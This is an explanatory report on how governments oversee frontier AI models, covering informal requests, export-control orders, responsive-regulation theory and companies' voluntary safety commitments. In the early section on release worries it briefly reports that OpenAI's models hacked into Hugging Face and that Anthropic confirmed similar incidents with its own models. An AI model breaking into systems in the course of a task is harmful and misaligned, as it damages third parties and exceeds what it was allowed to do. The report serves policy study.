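# From informal requests to binding orders in the oversight of frontier AI

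## What separates a request, a threat and an order

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Governments increasingly want to examine these models before release, and to be able to delay, restrict or remove them. Their methods range from a phone call to a fine. In the United States, where Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, officials have mostly relied on requests, which companies have mostly accepted. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department issued an order barring foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the order as "essentially forcing their withdrawal from the market".

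Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its new model, and OpenAI did. The result was much the same for most would-be users, who could not get the model. But the two cases have almost nothing in common legally, and much of the argument about AI oversight starts from that legal difference.

### What companies release, and why governments want a say

Companies often release a model first to a few selected organisations and then to paying customers, who use it over the internet while it runs on the company's servers. Some companies also publish a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, so that anyone can download and run it. The method of release determines what a government can still do afterwards, because a company can slow, alter or switch off a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights that other people have already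 downloaded.

Worry about hacking prompted most of the 2026 requests. Mythos 5 and its restricted consumer version, Fable 5, find software vulnerabilities with minimal prompting, according to *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026). This skill helps both defenders and attackers, so a few weeks' head start can help a bank or hospital patch its software first. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI's models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, in July, and that Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents with its own models. Governments also want a say after release, because some problems only appear then. For example, a jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block, may surface only when thousands of people start trying to find one.

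### Who does the asking

The two White House offices that matter most are the Office of the National Cyber Director, under Sean Cairncross, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios. Both took part in the June request to OpenAI, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Neither office can license or ban a model.

The Commerce Department has the testers. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates models under voluntary agreements with developers. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the model is capable of underneath. CAISI cannot stop a launch.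 Another part of the same department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, sometimes can, because it runs export controls: rules requiring a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign persons. (CAISI has since become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Commerce Department traces such changes to an executive order of 29 September 2026 that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch.)

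CAISI leads the unclassified testing, focusing on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The National Security Agency has a classified role. Under Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the agency's director decides which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". As a customer, the Pentagon can write conditions into contracts and exclude a supplier from defence work. By June 2026 it was in a legal fight with Anthropic over military use of the company's AI, a dispute that Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* counted among the signs of a turn towards intervention.

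It has become harder to separate the officials who test AI from those who make requests. In October 2026 Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the centre. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried a report that officials at the centre had recently received a request to report informally to a White House office. That request was also informal, but this one was made to civil servants.

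Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, tests models before release because leading companies let it, and it has no legal power to make them do so. The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, which gives the Commission power to demand documents, restrict a model and fine its provider.

### Seven steps from soft to hard

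An *informal request* is a government request that the company has no legal duty to meet. A *binding order* is an instruction backed by legal authority, with penalties for disobeying it. A *threat* is a request made while saying or hinting that, if the company refuses, it will suffer a harm the official can bring about. The harm can be unrelated to AI, such as a lost contract or a stalled merger review. An official who remarks that the company's export licences could run into trouble is making a threat, even in a friendly tone, whereas one who says that criminals will misuse its model is giving a warning, because the official does not control what the criminals do.

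The table ranks the steps by legal force. Its answers describe the usual position in US law, and most have exceptions.

| Step | May the company refuse? | What refusal costs | Must officials give reasons? | Can a court review it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Private ask | Yes | Goodwill | No | Rarely: there is no decision to challenge |
| 2. Public ask | Yes | Goodwill and reputation | No | Rarely |
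| 3. Signed voluntary commitment | Yes, and it can usually withdraw later | Reputation; after signing, perhaps a claim that the promise misled people | No | Not the promise as such |
| 4. Request with a stated or implied threat | Yes | Whatever the official has threatened | No | Yes, if the threat is unlawful coercion |
| 5. Formal demand for information | Only on legal grounds, such as excessive scope | A court order to comply, then fines or contempt | Officials must state their authority and what they want | Yes |
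| 6. Order to change or withdraw a product | No, unless someone suspends the order | Fines, sometimes prosecution | Usually, though security reasons may stay secret | Usually, but narrowly for export controls |
| 7. Penalty | No, but the company can contest it | Further penalties | Yes | Yes |

A step with more legal force does not always hurt a company more. A large company may worry less about a fine at step 7 than about an unfriendly phone call at step 1 from its biggest customer. Governments also skip steps. The ranking resembles the "enforcement pyramid" of regulatory theory, which has persuasion at its base and shutdown at its top, but nothing in US law requires officials to start at the bottom.

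### "Please hold this release for two weeks"

Suppose an official privately asks a company to delay a launch. The request isn't legally binding, so the company may launch that afternoon, and the official doesn't have to explain the request to anyone. But the company will consider who is asking and what else that person's government buys, tests and licenses.

In September 2026, the White House privately asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, which cites reports in Politico and Bloomberg. Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems first, and also gave the reason "Because they're American companies". The institute lost early access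 to the model and had nothing to appeal against, because its access had always depended on the companies' consent.

Now suppose the sentence becomes public. The company's legal position is unchanged, but customers, investors and rivals can see what it does next, and a refusal would embarrass the government. The request to OpenAI became public on 25 June 2026, when The Information reported on a memo from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Officials wanted the new model, GPT-5.6, to go first to a small set of government-approved partners. Altman told employees that this was not OpenAI's "preferred long term model", and hoped for a wider release a "couple of weeks later". OpenAI complied, and customers needed government clearance to get access (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). GPT-5.6 reached the public on 9 July, two weeks after the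 request became public.

A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official denied it, saying "No such permission is required or granted". The official was right about the law, because the review process in Executive Order 14409 is voluntary and companies can decline it without penalty, as The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* noted. But OpenAI did hold back the wide release, sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, and launched after CAISI's testing and several meetings. When companies wait for a permission that nobody claims the power to give, the situation is called *de facto licensing*.

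The executive order offers less protection against it than the official implied. Section 3(c) provides that nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. That wording does not remove agencies' powers under other laws, which section 5(a) expressly preserves. Ten days after President Trump signed the order, Anthropic's models were offline under export-control law. Section 5(c) adds that the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a company could not sue under the order if officials began to treat the voluntary review as compulsory.

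At the third step, the company signs a promise to hold releases for two weeks when the government asks. The request now covers future models, and a company that breaks the promise has to explain why. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Duball describes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Its four points concern internal controls on models, outside audits and a board-level committee to review progress, and it has no two-week clause. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Breaking a promise could still lead to legal trouble indirectly, for instance if customers or investors had relied on it.

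At the fourth step, the government adds a threat to its request: "Please hold this release for two weeks, and we won't have to look at your export licences." The company may still refuse, but the government itself will now impose a consequence if it does. An implied threat is harder to identify because officials may not mention a consequence at all. When officials approached OpenAI in June, Anthropic's models had been offline for less than two weeks. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that the administration was not suddenly taking a more heavy-handed approach. That may well be true, but OpenAI's executives would still have known that Anthropic's models had gone offline.

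Government pressure on a private party to do what no formal order has required is usually called *jawboning*. The term comes from "jawbone", American slang for talk, and took hold in politics in the 1960s, when the Kennedy and Johnson administrations pressed companies and unions to hold down prices and wages. Lawyers often use it more narrowly, for pressure that amounts to coercion. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* explains the term through *NRA v. Vullo*, in which the National Rifle Association, the gun-rights group, claimed that a New York regulator had pressured insurers to drop it. In 2024 the US Supreme Court unanimously let the claim go ahead. Jawboning is sometimes lawful, and the legal test is whether the pressure goes beyond persuasion and becomes coercion.

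A formal demand for information might read, "Send us your safety tests within two weeks." The company may still launch, but the agency will be watching and collecting evidence. This is the first step at which officials have to name their legal authority, and the first at which failing to reply is an offence or leads to one.

An order, unlike a request, is binding. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued one as an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs an export licence, with immediate effect. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) describes the letter as private and reports that Fable 5, released on a Tuesday, was offline by Friday. The restriction covered foreign access, but Americans lost the model too, so an order's practical effect can be much wider than its wording. Such orders are also unusually hard to challenge, because Congress exempted most export-control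 decisions from the statute ordinarily used to challenge agencies. This leaves a company mainly with constitutional claims and the argument that officials exceeded their powers.

By the time a penalty is being decided, the model has already been released. The two weeks are counted as days in breach, and the dispute is over what the company must pay.

Below the fifth step, officials usually do not have to give reasons for their decisions, and judges usually cannot review those reasons. Many of the 2026 decisions about American frontier models were made at these lower steps. Officials who want a quick result and no lawsuit have a strong incentive to stay below the fifth step.

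People disagreed about whether a formal voluntary process would help or make matters worse even before Executive Order 14409. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, reportedly warned Trump in May that voluntary review could harden into de facto licensing, and Trump postponed the signing. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, replied that dropping the order would leave officials getting access to models through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case. OpenAI's wait in June is closer to what Frazier and Rozenshtein feared than to what Sacks warned about, because the voluntary framework was not finished until August and OpenAI was waiting under no settled process.

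### Two questions, and what would count as an answer

Does moving up these steps make AI safer and oversight more legitimate? "Safer" and "legitimate" are vague enough to fit almost any outcome unless someone defines them in advance.

*Safety* means fewer or less severe harms from frontier models than would have occurred without the government's step, whether the harm comes from misuse, accident or a model acting on its own. A delay by itself does not count as safety. Evidence of a safety gain would be a specific flaw that testers found in the extra two weeks, a repair that held when they attacked the model again, or a hospital network that patched its systems in time. Evidence against one would be attackers who got the same capability from a different model, defenders who went without a useful tool, or companies that showed testers less the next time. Nobody can rerun a launch without the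 delay, so most of the evidence will be indirect.

*Legitimacy* means that officials use their power under rules that the company and outsiders can check. Popularity is a separate matter. The checks are fairly concrete:

- Does a law authorise the step?
- Did the standard exist beforehand, and could the company read it?
- Did officials give reasons, in public where they could?
- Did they treat comparable companies alike?
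- Could the company contest the decision before someone independent of the people who made it?

Whether an intervention is lawful does not determine whether it prevents harm. An unlawful threat might stop a dangerous launch, and a lawful, well-reasoned order might come too late to help anyone.

The American record of summer 2026 is weak by these checks. Bailey found in it "no clear standard, public explanation, or predictable process". The framework meant to supply a standard stayed secret. Companies saw a draft at a White House meeting on 4 August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found it still unpublished on 10 September. There may be a reasonable case for secrecy, since a published hacking benchmark would show developers what to train around, but the White House had not said whether that was the reason when Forlini reported on it. Large developers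 at least attended the meeting. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller ones complained about rules they could not read. A company in that position cannot tell whether officials are treating it like its rivals.

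## Why regulators start with persuasion

Asking first is convenient for officials, but there is also an old theory, *responsive regulation*, which holds that regulators should start with persuasion even when they could give an order, and become tougher only when a firm does not cooperate. It grew out of studies of factories, coal mines and nursing homes, where inspectors meet the same firms for years.

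John Scholz, a political scientist, worked out what a firm that cares only about money would do. Ian Ayres, a legal scholar, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, then added escalating sanctions and firms with mixed motives, and gave much the same advice.

### A game between a firm and an inspector

*Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) describes two pollution cases in California. In one district, a firm and the local agency agreed on changes to production instead of the scrubber that the law required. Scholz estimated that this cut pollution by about 100 tons a year, for $2 million. In another district, the two sides fought for years over a similar rule. The firm eventually installed the smallest scrubber it legally could and ran it badly, which cut pollution by at most 75 tons and probably cost over $3 million a year.

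Both sides gain from cooperating, but each also takes a risk. A firm can easily cheat a lenient agency, and the agency may still demand the scrubber after the firm has paid for its own solution. In the friendly case, the firm sent formal letters about its progress, but the agency would discuss them only unofficially, by phone.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The firm can comply or cheat, and the regulator can be flexible or strict, which gives the firm four possible payoffs. The numbers below are the usual textbook ones, in arbitrary units:

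- T = 5, the *temptation*: the firm cheats a flexible regulator.
- R = 3, the *reward*: the firm complies and the regulator is flexible.
- P = 1, the *punishment*: the firm cheats and the regulator is strict.
- S = 0, the *sucker's payoff*: the firm complies and the regulator is strict anyway.

If the firm and the regulator meet only once, the firm does better by cheating, whatever the regulator does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the regulator is lenient, and 1 instead of 0 if the regulator is strict. The regulator faces the same payoffs, so it does better by being strict. Each then gets 1, when both could have had 3 if the firm had complied and the regulator had been lenient.

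Repetition can change the answer. Suppose the regulator plays *tit-for-tat*, starting out flexible and then copying whatever the firm did in the previous round. Let w be the weight the firm gives to the next round compared with this one. It equals the value the firm places on later money relative to money now, multiplied by its estimate of the probability of another round. With w = 0.8, a firm that always complies gets 3 + 2.4 + 1.92 + ..., or 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. A firm that always cheats gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, for a weighted total of 9. A firm that alternates between cheating and complying gets 5, then 0 while the regulator retaliates, then 5 again, for a weighted total of 13.9.

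| Weight on the next round (w) | Always comply | Always cheat | Cheat and comply in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 6.7 |
| 2/3 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 9 | 13.9 |

Complying beats constant cheating when w is above (T − R)/(T − P), which is 2/4. It beats taking turns when w is above (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3. Cooperation therefore needs a w of at least 2/3, the higher of the two thresholds, and at exactly 2/3 the firm is indifferent. Scholz relied on a result by the political scientist Robert Axelrod: if neither of these ways of cheating beats tit-for-tat, no other strategy does. With the California payoffs, the threshold was 0.5. Scholz estimated that an ordinary corporation's cost of capital gave it a w of about 0.8, well above that.

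A firm has less reason to cooperate when it may not deal with the agency again. If the same corporation sees only an 80% chance of another round, its w falls to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, just below the 2/3 that the textbook payoffs require. Slow detection has a similar effect. If an agency needs two years instead of one to discover what a firm did, Scholz treated the rounds as longer, which also cuts w from 0.8 to 0.64. In a round the firm knows is the last, w is zero, so it cheats.

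Tit-for-tat may not work against an act that nobody can undo. The gain from doing it once may be unusually large, and if T rises from 5 to just 6, the threshold becomes (6 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 1, which no real firm reaches. The regulator may also be unable to tolerate the one evasion that tit-for-tat allows before retaliating. At w = 0.8, endless cooperation is worth 15 to the regulator too, so if a single evasion does 100 worth of harm to the public, no amount of later good behaviour makes up for it. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model could be such an act, because retaliation might deter the company from doing it again but would not reverse the release.

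### What punishing first would cost

Scholz assumes that firms care only about profit. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) thought this was true of only some firms, some of the time. Braithwaite had interviewed executives and watched inspections in several industries, and had seen nursing homes agree to expensive changes in places where the authorities never prosecuted anyone. When asked why, managers said that the law required the changes or that the inspector was right about what residents needed. The same manager's motives could also change from greed to conscience within a month.

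A regulator that treats such people as crooks may lose their goodwill. "Public Aid nurses always assume the worst," one administrator complained of a rival inspectorate. Ayres and Braithwaite compare this with a boss who hands an employee $50 to buy flowers for a sick colleague. The employee feels trusted, although the boss could obviously punish a theft. If the boss adds that anyone who doesn't spend every penny on flowers will lose their job, the employee no longer feels trusted.

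Persuasion alone fails because it leaves evaders unpunished. Chester Bowles, who worked in American price control during the Second World War, estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably obey too, but only if they believed that the government would punish the 5%.

Punishment also takes time and leaves regulators with less information. A mine inspectorate that turns to prosecution first will spend more time in court than in mines, as Ayres and Braithwaite put it. Friendly inspectors hear more. Braithwaite often saw mine safety directors and directors of nursing take an inspector aside to point out a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix. These insiders had a reason to talk because the inspector could force the company to act. AI testers depend on similar cooperation when a developer voluntarily hands over a model with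 its safeguards removed.

Ayres and Braithwaite add that persuasion matters more where technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that a legal threshold defining a "frontier" model soon goes out of date, and proposes regulating the companies instead of the models. Scholz's game gives another reason to regulate companies, because a regulator may deal with a model only once but will deal with its developer again over the next one.

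### Up the pyramid and down again

Each layer of the *enforcement pyramid* is a regulatory tool, and the layers narrow towards the top because the regulator uses the higher tools less often. In Ayres and Braithwaite's example, which would suit workplace safety, an inspector first tries to persuade the firm to comply. If that fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes. After that it suspends the firm's licence or shuts the plant temporarily, and finally it revokes the licence.

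Without the upper layers, a firm's best response to a request is often to stall. Delay postpones the cost of complying and may win concessions, even if the firm intends to comply eventually. If each refusal moves the firm up a layer, the firm loses more by stalling than it gains. The top layer also covers firms that no fine will deter, because they are irrational or the offence is too profitable. Revoking a licence stops such a firm from operating, whether or not it is willing to comply.

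Ayres and Braithwaite went further and argued that regulators with harsher sanctions at the top of the pyramid can do more of their work through persuasion at its base. Their evidence was a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, some of which had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. The Reserve Bank could take over banks, and the broadcasting regulator could close a station. Ayres and Braithwaite called these agencies "benign big guns", but admitted that the data could not show whether they achieved more than others. Scholz's model only partly supports the argument. In it, the outcome depends on the gap between the penalties that cooperative and evasive firms face, so raising every firm's penalty by the same amount has no effect.

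The regulator also has to ease off once a firm reforms. With the textbook payoffs, a firm with w = 0.8 that has just cheated and now faces a strict regulator will return to compliance if the regulator plays tit-for-tat. Complying gets the firm 0 for one round and 3 in every later round, worth 12 in total, while continuing to cheat gets it 1 a round, worth 5. If the regulator never forgives, complying gets the firm 0 in every round, so it keeps cheating. Braithwaite also valued forgiveness because people who find that the regulator accepts their reform are more likely to believe in it themselves.

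A second pyramid covers a whole industry. It starts with self-regulation and rises to "enforced self-regulation", where firms write their own rules and the government approves and enforces them. The next level is ordinary regulation with discretionary penalties, and the top level is regulation with automatic penalties. The AI companies' joint commitment of September 2026 is self-regulation, the lowest level.

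Braithwaite later argued in *Rewards and Regulation* (2002) that punishments are more useful to regulators than rewards, since firms tend to game the rewards. *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite's overview on a personal website, includes a pyramid of "networked escalation", in which a weak regulator gets tougher by recruiting allies.

### What happened when researchers tested it

Evidence for the separate parts of the theory is easier to find than evidence for the whole sequence. The most direct test is Nielsen and Parker's 2009 paper, *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, which used a survey of large Australian businesses about their competition and consumer law enforcer, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission. Firms reported how the commission had reacted to them during an investigation and how it had then responded to their own reactions. Nielsen and Parker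 used the answers to compare tit-for-tat enforcement with a "restorative" style, which relies on dialogue and repairing the harm.

The survey found that regulators rarely used tit-for-tat. There was a little evidence that it improved firms' behaviour when they did, and none that it improved firms' attitudes. The restorative style had clearer effects, but only on attitudes. These results are weak evidence for a theory that predicts both improvements. They are also weak evidence against it, because a survey can reveal little about the effects of something regulators rarely do.

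*The Fels Effect* (Parker and Nielsen, 2011) used the same survey, which 999 businesses had answered in 2004 and 2005, but sorted firms by how they saw the commission. Some found it threatening, some did not, and a minority considered it both strong and fair. Firms that only feared the commission had somewhat better compliance management. Those that saw it as strong and fair had better attitudes as well as better management, as Ayres and Braithwaite would predict. But a firm's resources and management style probably mattered more than its view of the regulator. The direction of causation is also uncertain, since a firm that already behaves well has less reason to find its regulator unfair.

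Two later studies looked at narrower settings. van Duin, Dekker and colleagues (2018) tested whether responsive regulation improved the quality of the information that firms report to authorities. On average it did not, but the effect varied with the firm's time horizon, which is close to what w measures in Scholz's game. *Enhanced enforcement outcomes through a responsive regulation approach to sales tax enforcement* (2017) used a quasi-experimental setting in which officials worked closely with businesses that had evaded sales tax, and held back harsher penalties from those that tried to comply. It reported that enforcement improved. However, sales tax suits the theory unusually well because the duty to pay is clear and recurs.

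*Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) hypothesizes that tit-for-tat works better when the regulator can bring the law into line with what firms already think is right, which could explain such uneven results. If so, firms could resist a sanction that looks arbitrary even when the regulator times it perfectly.

### Where the pyramid breaks

Ayres and Braithwaite themselves raised the problem of missing intermediate penalties. Suppose there are five offences of rising seriousness, and the law provides only two penalties, which fit the third and fourth. The public will not accept either penalty for the two mildest offences, so those go unpunished, and the worst offence is punished too lightly. Similarly, a regulator whose only penalty is closing a television station will almost never impose it, and the station knows this. Usually only a legislature can add intermediate penalties.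 The European Union has done so for AI, but as of June 2026, no US federal statute gave officials a fine designed for developers that refused a safety request.

An agency can make a drastic sanction believable by using it once, in a case it is sure to win. This is risky because firms resent the display of force, and an agency that loses in court or backs down shows everyone that it was bluffing. Keith Hawkins found that British water pollution inspectors faced this risk every day. The fines were tiny, so inspectors talked up the humiliation of a court appearance and hoped that no firm would test the threat. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models at least showed that the US government would use a severe sanction on a leading AI company.

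Tit-for-tat also assumes a single regulator. *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), a review of the evidence, warns that wide discretion can lead to inconsistency and favouritism, and that differences between agencies can undermine the whole system. As a rough illustration, suppose one agency plays tit-for-tat perfectly, but a second punishes the firm in one round out of three, regardless of what the firm has done. The average reward for complying with a flexible regulator falls from 3 to 2, and the average temptation falls from 5 to about 3.7. The value of w needed for cooperation rises from 2/3 to 5/6, so Scholz's ordinary corporation, with a w of 0.8, no longer cooperates, even if the second agency had good reasons for punishing it.

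Capture is harder to prevent, because it develops under the same conditions as cooperation. In the Australian study, agencies prosecuted less when they oversaw few firms in one industry, sent the same inspectors each time and hired from that industry. This could mean that trust had developed, or that the firms had won the inspectors over. Agencies often respond by rotating staff, but this breaks up cooperative relationships as well as corrupting ones. Ayres and Braithwaite preferred to let a public interest group see everything the regulator sees, sit in on negotiations and have the same right to sue. A trade union could do this for workplace safety. It would be much harder with classified tests of a model's hacking ability, because the government would have to give the outsiders security clearances and might not want them to sue.

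Some critics also argue that the pyramid starts too late. Baldwin and Black (2007), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, treat the response to a violation as one task among several. A regulator must also detect violations, develop suitable tools, and check whether those tools work. They warn that a regulator that neglects these other tasks may be "shooting in the dark". Scholz found that cooperation becomes less attractive when an agency gets better at monitoring cooperative firms but no better at monitoring evasive ones. In one of his examples, the threshold for cooperation rose from 0.67 to 0.92. Voluntary AI testing could easily have this effect, since it exposes the flaws of the companies that take part.

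The most important objection for AI is that some risks are too grave to start with persuasion. A warning letter is a poor first response to something that could kill thousands of people. One alternative is to invert the pyramid, starting strictly and easing off later. *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) describes regulators who did this with new energy efficiency requirements, relaxing once they knew which firms were willing to comply. Mistakes in energy efficiency do less harm, so the example shows only that regulators can work in that order. Drug safety is a closer parallel. Ayres and Braithwaite counted Australia's drug regulators among the "benign big guns" because they could keep a product off the market but hardly ever prosecuted. When a drug needs approval before sale, officials can be patient and friendly because the company can't sell it while they talk.

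### What the theory requires, and what AI oversight has

Responsive regulation assumes that there is a rule to comply with. In Ayres and Braithwaite's model, inspectors try to persuade firms to meet existing legal standards, and move up the pyramid to tougher measures when firms fall short. Ayres and Braithwaite also insist that the law should cap the penalties and that firms should be able to appeal to independent courts. But an AI company that refuses an informal request breaks no rule, so the theory does not justify punishing the refusal.

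Even where a rule exists, the argument for starting with persuasion depends on five conditions. AI companies meet the first fairly well, but the other four are in doubt, especially consistency.

| Condition | Why the theory needs it | Frontier AI companies and the US government in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated dealings | A firm gives up today's gain only for the sake of later rounds | Mostly met: a few companies keep returning with new models. It could fail if a company is near collapse, or believes that one launch will decide the race |
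| A credible top | Firms stall if refusal leads nowhere | Partly met: the June order showed that officials would act. But the government also relies on these companies, and no sanction recalls published weights |
| Graduated middle steps | Officials hesitate to use an extreme penalty for a modest refusal | In doubt: no federal law on frontier AI sets out a series of rising penalties |
| Good information | The regulator must know who cheated, and the firm must know what counts as cheating | In doubt on both sides: testers depend on voluntary access, and the testing framework was still unpublished in September |
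| One consistent regulator | Cooperation must reliably earn better treatment | Most in doubt: White House offices, the Commerce Department, the NSA and the Pentagon all deal with the same companies, for different purposes |

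## The asking stage: voluntary commitments and testing before release

A *voluntary commitment* is a company's public promise about safety that no regulator can directly enforce. The American and British governments began collecting such promises in 2023 and soon asked to test models before release. Companies signed readily, but they kept some promises much better than others, and testers sometimes had to wait for access.

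### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to red-team their models (attack them to find dangerous abilities), share information about risks with governments and each other, guard unreleased weights, and report publicly on their models' abilities and limits.

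The July text covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Read literally, it did not apply to a company's new model if a rival already had a slightly better one. The September text closed this gap by comparing each new model with the company's own best one.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text. They searched what the 16 companies had disclosed by the end of 2024 for evidence that each company had met each indicator. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

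The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, while Apple scored lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Companies did best on promises that were easy to keep. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also helps market the models, but eleven scored zero on protecting model weights. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let official testers use their models directly. The average score for labelling AI-made sound and images was 92%, but half the companies passed automatically because none of their models produced either.

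These scores measure disclosure as much as behaviour. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Some of the scoring was generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse images. The scores also don't measure what signing changed, since a company that was already red-teaming its models got full credit for continuing to do so.

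Nobody has formally cancelled the commitments. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but the companies had made these promises separately and had said they would keep them until regulations covering the same issues came into force. No such federal regulations exist yet, so the promises arguably still stand. However, Wang and colleagues point out that the White House never set up a way to check whether the companies kept them.

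### Seoul and the safety frameworks

The British and South Korean governments got a more demanding promise at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, according to the UK government, and the total later reached 20. The government was still adding names to its official page in February 2025. Signatories agreed to decide in advance which risks would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below that level. Each company would choose its own thresholds and publish them in a safety framework.

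By November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories had published no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, Zhipu.ai and 01.AI.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 existing frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. They adapted the criteria from industries with decades of practice in managing risk, such as aviation and nuclear power, so the scores make the frameworks look worse than they are. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have done far better without inventing new practices.

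The main weakness was how much discretion companies kept. Most wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate", and it was often unclear who would decide. Several measured their risks relative to competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. Some weakened their frameworks in later versions without clearly justifying the changes. An outsider would struggle to show that a company had broken promises like these.

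That matters more now that legislators have built on the frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act also asks signatories to submit a framework to the AI Office. A promise first made voluntarily to two governments has therefore become partly enforceable. But a company can lower its risk of a violation by promising less, and Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation.

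### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that critics thought this broke promises Google had made to the White House and at the Seoul summit. Google's head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, explained on 3 April that the release was "experimental". By then, Google had already offered the model to all its hundreds of millions of free users.

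The model card appeared 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety, according to TIME. On 28 April Google added a 17-page account of its tests, which had found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The account mentioned outside testers without naming them.

The Seoul signatories had promised to report publicly on their models' risks and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments were involved in assessing those risks. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier development, argues that Google's late report violated the spirit of the commitments. It considers Google's silence about government testing an explicit violation. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter from PauseAI's UK branch accusing Google of a breach of trust.

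Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. It told TIME that it had shared the model with Britain's AI Security Institute, though only after the release, and it named three other outside testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

The commitments set no deadline for reports, which weakens the complaint about lateness. The complaint about outside testers is stronger. Google took five months to say whether a government had tested its model, and a company that won't disclose this hasn't explained the role of outside testers.

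Bad publicity was the only penalty. It may have had some effect, since Google published more after the criticism in April and named its testers after the letter in August. But the letter also asked Google to define "deployment" as the moment the public gets access, to report on a fixed timetable, and to name its testers and their testing dates for every release. Google did not agree to any of these requests in its published replies.

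Other companies also avoided keeping their promises. OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). When the letter came out, Elon Musk's company xAI had not released a safety report for Grok 4, which it had launched in July.

### Testing by agreement

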